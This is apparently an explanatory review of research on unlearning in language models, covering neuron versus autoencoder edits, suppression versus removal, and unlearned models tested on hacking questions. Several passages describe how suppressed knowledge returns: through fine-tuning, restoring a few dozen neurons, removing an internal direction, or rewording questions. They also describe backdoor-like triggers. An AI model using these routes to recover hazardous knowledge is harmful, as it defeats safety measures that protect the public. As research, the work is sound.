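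The side effects are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues count correct answers to unrelated questions, not unchanged ones, and give no score for the model before erasure. Depending on whether the smaller model started at 65% or 95%, FeatureErase either did almost no harm or destroyed more than a third of its unrelated knowledge. The two methods also didn't have to change the same number of weights. The neuron method probably deleted far too much, since it left only a fifth of unrelated answers correct, and a stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap.

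FeatureErase may edit only neurons. Its final formula identifies each weight only by its layer and column, and a column of that matrix is one neuron's output vector. As printed, the method therefore zeroes whole neurons and uses the autoencoder only to choose them, although Chen and colleagues say it is more precise because it changes individual weights instead of whole output vectors. If the method works as printed, its results are good evidence for using features to choose which neurons to edit, but they don't count against editing neurons.

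An earlier experiment in the same paper compared features with neurons without changing any weights. In the smaller model, removing a fact's most active features from the running state lowered the probability of the right answer by 85%, compared with 45% for neurons. The drop was 73% with an autoencoder trained on the feed-forward activations themselves, which allows a closer comparison with neurons. The drops for features are probably slightly overstated, because Chen and colleagues removed features by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and any error in the reconstruction would also have lowered the probability.

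### The price of an autoencoder

That error itself reduces the model's utility. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's running state at a single layer usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq argued that papers tended to obscure this damage by reporting the rise in loss on a linear scale, where going from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as going from 4.5 to 5.0 but is far worse. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the right curve for converting loss into computation is usually hard to find, so the estimate is rough.

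An experimenter can avoid this loss by computing ε for each token and adding it back after changing the features. If no feature is clamped, the model then behaves exactly as before. But clamping doesn't change anything in ε, so if the autoencoder has no feature for a rare fact, the fact passes through unchanged in the error term. Even tens of thousands of features might not cover a rare fact about a private person. MicroEdit avoids the loss differently, using a switch that skips the autoencoder on most inputs, but this relies on recognising the right inputs.

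Using features also requires training an autoencoder, which Khoriaty and colleagues call slow and expensive. They say this restricts the approach in practice to models that already have autoencoders. That is why so many of these experiments use Gemma 2, for which Google released a full set. None of the experiments used a model with more than nine billion parameters. Editing neurons requires no second network, which is a strong argument for it if neurons turn out to be nearly as easy to interpret as features.

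### The renewed case for neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that individual neurons are useful units for explaining what a model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of a model cause a given output and found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse an account as autoencoder features do. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the original evidence for superposition. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model, which Cammarata attributes to faults in the model's design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the wider argument a working hypothesis.

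Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the measurements for language models in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studies the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert networks, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others.

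AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a second model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since most random text has nothing to do with any particular neuron. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

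If a neuron matters only when it is strongly active, and is strongly active on few inputs, ablating it should affect few inputs, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a fact. But the experiment kept a different 7.8% of neurons for each token, so it doesn't show that the same 92% could be removed for every token. Bushnaq's complaint about plain scales also applies here, because in a strong model even a 2.9% rise in loss may be equivalent to undoing a good deal of training. A neuron with one main role can also have a rare second one, and losing that role would hardly change an average over many tokens.

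Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The neuron that adds "John" both for the password cracker and for the Gospel author contributes one concept each time, so it may not count towards the 1%, but deleting it would weaken both facts. A low rate of mixed contributions therefore makes neurons easier to interpret, but deleting one can still damage unrelated knowledge.

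The automated description of when that neuron activates doesn't mention "John". This is a problem for methods such as selective pruning, which choose neurons by activity alone. An operator who also read the output vector would at least know to test the model on other people named John before deleting the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. For the capital of Ireland, one might expect neurons for Ireland, for capitals and for European cities, each of which helps with thousands of other answers. An operator can then predict which other facts an edit might damage, which an opaque score wouldn't allow, but can't prevent the damage just by predicting it. On this account, side effects come more from related facts sharing the same concepts than from unrelated concepts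 sharing a neuron, so an autoencoder feature for "Ireland" would have the same drawback.

Third, a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when the experimenter moves it to most other layers. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues could unlearn facts just as well through the wrong output vectors. If outputs have much the same meaning in all layers, a neuron almost anywhere can learn to cancel another neuron's contribution.

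### Neurons needed per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
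|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number rose with model size in every family, but the share fell, from 37.9% of all neurons to 21.5% in Gemma 3. None of these models is as sparse as Goodfire's 7.8% figure suggests, which left out a network in each layer that processes every token. inneratom-ai included that network and kept about 18% of the same model's active neurons using Goodfire's rule, or 12% using a more efficient way of choosing them.

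Neurons may also look more selective than they are partly because the mixture-of-experts design sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, a simple clustering of the same tokens made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where the sorting depends much less on which token it is.

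A higher count suggests that more neurons support each answer in a large model, so an operator would have to change more of them to erase a fact. The share has more to do with side effects. If each token used a random set of neurons, a neuron that helps with one fact would also be in use on 38% of other tokens in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. Deleting one neuron would then disturb less of what a large model does, but it would also do less to erase the fact. In practice the sets aren't random, and most of the 286,000 neurons presumably help with grammar and context instead of the fact. The count is therefore an upper limit on how widely a fact is spread, and probably a very loose one.

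## What the neurons show after unlearning

Training can stop a model from giving an answer by weakening whatever made the answer likely (removal) or by leaving that in place and adding something that counteracts it (suppression). The answer disappears from the model's output either way, so an ordinary test of forgetting can't distinguish them. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by which one they aim for, but a method designed for removal may achieve only suppression. To find out which occurred, researchers compare the model's neurons before and after unlearning.

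In 2024, an early study of output vectors by Hong, Yu and colleagues introduced ConceptVectors, a benchmark built from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They listed the tokens that each output vector promotes most and kept the vectors whose tokens clearly belonged to one concept, such as Harry Potter. To confirm the link, they added noise to a vector and checked that the model got worse specifically at questions about that concept. Common unlearning methods made the models much worse at such questions but hardly changed the vectors. When the researchers damaged the vectors directly, adversarial prompts were less successful at recovering the knowledge.

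An intact output vector doesn't prove that the model still uses it. Unlearning could have changed the neuron's input vectors so that it no longer activated on text about Harry Potter. But the content would still be in the weights, and any later training that reactivated the neuron would bring that content back. The benchmark also covers only concepts that have a recognisable vector of their own, and many facts may not have one.

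### Support and opposition

A neuron can raise or lower an answer's score, and comparing these positive and negative contributions gives a more direct test. In the example of Ireland's capital, suppose again that "London" has a fixed score of 3, while some neurons add 6 points to "Dublin" and others subtract 1, giving it a score of 5. Unlearning could lower that score to 1 either by reducing the positive contribution from 6 to 2 or by increasing the negative one from 1 to 5.

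| Version of the model | Support | Opposition | Score for "Dublin" | Probability of "Dublin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +6 | −1 | 5 | 0.88 |
| After removal | +2 | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| After suppression | +6 | −5 | 1 | 0.12 |

The last two models behave identically on this question. Suppose someone then trains both on other text, and the training happens to halve the opposition. The probability of "Dublin" rises only to 0.18 after removal, but it rises to 0.62 after suppression, and the suppressed model gives the old answer again.

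Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for these two patterns in Llama 3.2 3B. They used FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about celebrities, which tests facts the model learned in its original training. They define a neuron's contribution as

A = h × (slope of P with respect to h),

where h is the neuron's value at one token and P is the probability of the answer the model should forget. This uses a single slope, where Dai and colleagues added up 20. Yang and colleagues also count more things as neurons, including every number that the attention layers compute as a query, key, value or output.

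To measure the loss of support, they took each neuron's highest A across the tokens of a prompt, averaged it over the forget set, and calculated how far it fell after unlearning. They did the same with the lowest A to measure the growth of opposition. With most of the common methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, opposition grew much more than support fell. They call the neurons that come to oppose the answer "spurious unlearning neurons".

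With gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers. The new opposition was mainly in the attention queries and keys, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Yang and colleagues think this opposition cuts the links between tokens that the model needs to recall the fact. If so, checking only the feed-forward output vectors would miss much of the change.

The single slope makes these measurements less reliable than they look. In the two-answer example, a neuron's A is the points it contributes multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.105 when P is 0.88 and 0.25 when P is 0.5. If unlearning stopped at P = 0.5, every neuron's contribution would look 2.4 times as large, whether it supported or opposed the answer, even if the neuron hadn't changed. Opposition would seem to have grown, and the larger values could hide a real loss of support. This effect might partly explain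 why support also increased after gradient difference, which surprised Yang and colleagues.

In their other test, which doesn't depend on slopes, they converted the running state after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and checked whether the right answer was more likely than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the model lacked the fact, the right answer should be more likely about half the time. After gradient difference, the rate was only about 20% in layers 18 to 27. Missing knowledge wouldn't explain a rate so far below chance, so this is good evidence of suppression. The low rate could also help an outsider work out which facts a developer tried to remove.

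### Penalising new opposition

SSIUU, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

L = (gradient difference loss) + λ × (sum of (A_now − A_previous)²).

The sum covers only the parts of the model that currently contribute negatively to the answer. If a training step changes one of these contributions from −1 to −1.5, the penalty is 0.25λ, while reducing a positive contribution from 6 to 5.5 adds no penalty. Training can still lower the answer's probability, but it incurs less penalty by weakening positive contributions than by strengthening negative ones.

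To save computation, SSIUU calculates A during training for individual weights instead of neurons. The penalty requires second derivatives, which take about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The penalty also compares each step with the one before, so it slows the growth of opposition without holding it at its original level. On FaithUn, a λ ten times smaller gave little protection, and a λ ten times larger made the model worse at questions it should still answer.

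Yang and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further, either on a tenth of the forgotten questions or on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. After the first kind of training, they tested the models on the remaining forgotten questions. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.2. KLUE applies gradient difference to only a selected 10% of feed-forward neurons, and the general tests include MMLU and GSM8K.

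| Method | Retained facts | General tests | Forgotten facts after training on a tenth of them | Forgotten facts after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89% | 57% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 58% | 54% | 68% | 17% |
| Gradient difference | 81% | 56% | 48% | 33% |
| KLUE | 82% | 57% | 57% | 28% |
| RMU | 78% | 56% | 53% | 14% |
| NPO | 78% | 60% | 18% | 19% |
| SSIUU | 85% | 56% | 15% | 13% |

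Every method started at 0% on the forgotten facts because Yang and colleagues left out the questions that the unlearned model still got right. Each question has three options, so guessing would give 33%. Further training could therefore raise accuracy towards 33% just by shuffling the model's answers, without restoring any knowledge. The results in the last column are weak evidence that ordinary training restores facts in this model, because none is clearly above 33%. In Qwen2.5 3B, though, accuracy reached 64% after gradient ascent followed by ordinary training.

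The results for training on a tenth of the forgotten questions are more convincing, because four of the methods are well above 33%. SSIUU's narrow lead over NPO means little, since the forget set has only about 33 questions and each counts for at least three percentage points. The gap was wider in Qwen2.5, 5% for SSIUU and 23% for NPO, but still only about four questions.

KLUE, the method in this comparison that selects neurons, produced forgetting no more durable than gradient difference did when it trained the whole model. This fits what Lee and colleagues found when they unlearned facts through the wrong output vectors. If training can cancel a fact from almost anywhere, limiting the update to a tenth of the neurons doesn't stop it from adding influences that oppose the fact. SSIUU seems more promising because it restricts the kind of change instead of its location.

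### Public checkpoints unlearned on hacking

Yang and colleagues trained the models they examined. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had released after unlearning the hacking questions in WMDP. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, and concluded partly from this that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge.

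凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that the researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 questions and scored them in two ways. The usual way is to show the model four options and see which letter it chooses. The other is to leave out the letters and compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. For a harmless question about which port encrypted web traffic normally uses, the model is correct under the first method if it chooses "B", and under the second if it gives "443" a higher probability than the other numbers.

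Some of the models chose the right letter only about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared the text of the answers instead of their letters, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. To choose a letter, a model has to read the options, pick one and match it to its letter. Unlearning can disrupt any of these steps without affecting the model's knowledge of the fact, as RMU probably did to the Gemma model that mostly answered "A".

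A model can rank the right answer highly without containing the fact. Some right answers may be more natural phrases than the wrong ones, and a model would still rank them higher after losing the fact. Testing a model trained without any text about hacking would show how often this happens. The 23 models also don't represent 23 independent methods, so 14 out of 23 isn't an estimate of how often unlearning fails in general.

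The remaining nine models haven't necessarily lost the knowledge, though. After unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer ranked first only 32% to 47% of the time. Shone and Dunlap found that hacking questions shifted these models' internal states in a common direction, and removing that direction raised the rate to between 72% and 84%. If these percentages cover the same questions as the main count, the K-FADE and CUT models are among these nine, yet they kept much of what they knew. Because removing a direction teaches a model nothing about hacking, this is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained than a recovery after more training would be.

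### Triggers and blocked answers

According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap found two main kinds of suppression. One resembles a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input sets off. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual multiple-choice test worked this way.

The other kind blocks the answer late in the model. The right answer seems to become the top candidate partway through the layers, then falls behind other candidates near the output. This happened with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (which is designed to withstand later training). These methods strengthened a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, making their activations 3 to 50 times as large, or several hundred times as large with TAR.

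In a few models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their original state made some of the suppressed answers the model's top choice again. That is roughly 0.01% of the neurons in one of these models, which has about 460,000. The procedure would not help an attacker, since anyone who has the original neurons also has the original model. But it is persuasive evidence that the answers were still stored in the rest of the model, because so few neurons are unlikely to contain them all. In the first part of the study, by contrast, making the model lose a fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

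The late blocking looks a lot like the opposition that Yang and colleagues found with gradient ascent and NPO. The two studies place it in different parts of the model, but Shone and Dunlap studied feed-forward neurons, which don't include the attention queries and keys. Both studies could be right, since training can add opposition in several places at once.

### Knowledge that came back

Behavioural studies support the same conclusion. Deeb and Roger (2024) found that later training on some of the removed facts restored others that could not be inferred from them. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, according to 凤凰网. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) calls this result definitive proof that the methods had not removed the facts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft found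 that changing the questions recovered information about the TOFU authors that the model was meant to forget in 73% to 84% of attempts, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

The four unlearned models in the Microsoft study had looked successful by the usual measures, with forget quality between 0.77 and 0.999 and model utility of about 0.5. But the recovery rates probably overstate how much the models still knew. In the paper's example of a complete recovery, the model says that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. A retrained reference model would presumably guess it too, so the unlearned models' recovery rates should be compared with that model's rate. The automatic judge also made mistakes, and a human who checked ten of its decisions agreed with seven.

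### How suppression flatters utility

Removing unwanted knowledge must also damage knowledge the model should keep if the two share neurons. Suppression can avoid much of that damage because it leaves the shared neurons unchanged. A method may therefore score well on utility mainly because it removed very little.

The TOFU results from Yang and colleagues seem to show this. They removed 40 questions from Llama 3.2 3B, then retrained the model on four of them and tested it on the other 36. DPO here means training the model to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer. All scores are ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100.

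| Method | Forgotten answers | Retained answers | Real authors and world facts | Forgotten answers after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90 | 94 | 91 | – |
| KLUE | 19 | 87 | 93 | 44 |
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 88 | 92 | 49 |
| Gradient difference | 19 | 89 | 93 | 45 |
| DPO | 20 | 92 | 92 | 87 |
| RMU | 14 | 94 | 92 | 88 |
| SSIUU | 18 | 93 | 92 | 32 |

RMU is the best method by the first three columns, with the lowest score on forgotten answers and no measurable harm to the rest. But after training on only four questions, the model again gave nearly all the other forgotten answers. DPO did almost as well on the retained answers, and the answers it removed came back just as easily. Models treated with the three more damaging methods recovered much less.

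The lower scores in the last column may not reflect any recovery. Llama 2 scored 36 on TOFU's questions before it had learned anything about the authors, so SSIUU's 32 after further training is about what a model with no knowledge of them would get, and the scores in the 40s are only slightly higher. The scores of 14 to 20 before further training are suspiciously low, since a model that had only forgotten the authors should do better.

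SSIUU is an exception to the pattern because it does little damage and little of the forgotten knowledge returns, so durable forgetting doesn't always have to be harmful. Gradient ascent is also an exception on FaithUn, where it did the most damage to retained facts in both models and its forgetting was among the easiest to reverse.

A trigger can make utility tests even less informative. If only text about cybersecurity sets off the disruption, a model can behave almost exactly like the original on law, medicine and arithmetic. It does worse on harmless questions about security, such as how to configure a firewall. MMLU barely covers such questions, so a developer could unknowingly release a model of little use to people who defend networks.

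Blocking answers late in the model is more likely to be noticed. Neurons that are active on all text affect everything the model writes, so making them 50 times as active should do widespread damage. This might be why gradient ascent and NPO left Gemma 2 2B almost unable to do grade-school arithmetic in tests by Wang and colleagues, although nobody appears to have checked that model's neurons. Suppression can badly damage the model without removing the knowledge.

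Testing whether knowledge returns after more training would expose many of these cases, but a model can also pass that test because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that three badly damaged versions of Llama 3.1 8B regained at most 1.2 percentage points on the forgotten material. Models that unlearning had hardly changed also passed, because they had almost nothing to regain. But severe damage doesn't guarantee lasting forgetting. Versions of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU and a method called RSV fell close to the level of guessing, then regained 28 and 27 points.

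A fairer comparison would measure forgetting after further training, then compare the side effects of methods that had reached the same level of forgetting. The kind of further training also matters, because harmless retraining is an easier test than training on relevant questions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that its method, JensUn, balances forgetting and utility better than competing methods and strongly resists harmless retraining. But on TOFU, ordinary instruction training left every method that Yang and colleagues tried with scores between 20 and 27, including the two whose forgetting almost completely reversed after training on four relevant questions.

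### Where suppression may be enough

For many purposes, such as stopping a chatbot from reproducing a novel, it may not matter whether the knowledge is still in the weights. If customers can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers, nobody outside the company can retrain it or restore its neurons. Suppressing knowledge is also easier to undo than removing it if the developer makes a mistake, and it can spare related knowledge that removal would damage.

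Suppression still has to work when questions are reworded, because users can reword them without access to the weights. The results from Gupta and colleagues are discouraging about how well it holds up against determined users, but less so about ordinary ones. When the researchers simply translated the questions into seven other languages, only 3% of the answers revealed the forgotten information. That figure may be too low, since they detected leaks by looking for overlapping words and found none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

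The argument is much weaker for private data. Someone who asks a company to delete their address may reasonably expect it to be gone, but a thief who stole the weights could recover an address that was only suppressed. The argument is weakest for hazardous knowledge in models whose weights are public, because anyone can train them further and bring the suppressed facts back.

Many companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which lets outsiders alter it to some extent without seeing the weights. Yang and colleagues cite these services as a reason to test forgetting under further training. A company that relies on suppression could retest each customer's version before allowing its use, and refuse any version in which the forgotten material had returned. It can't do that for a model people have already downloaded.
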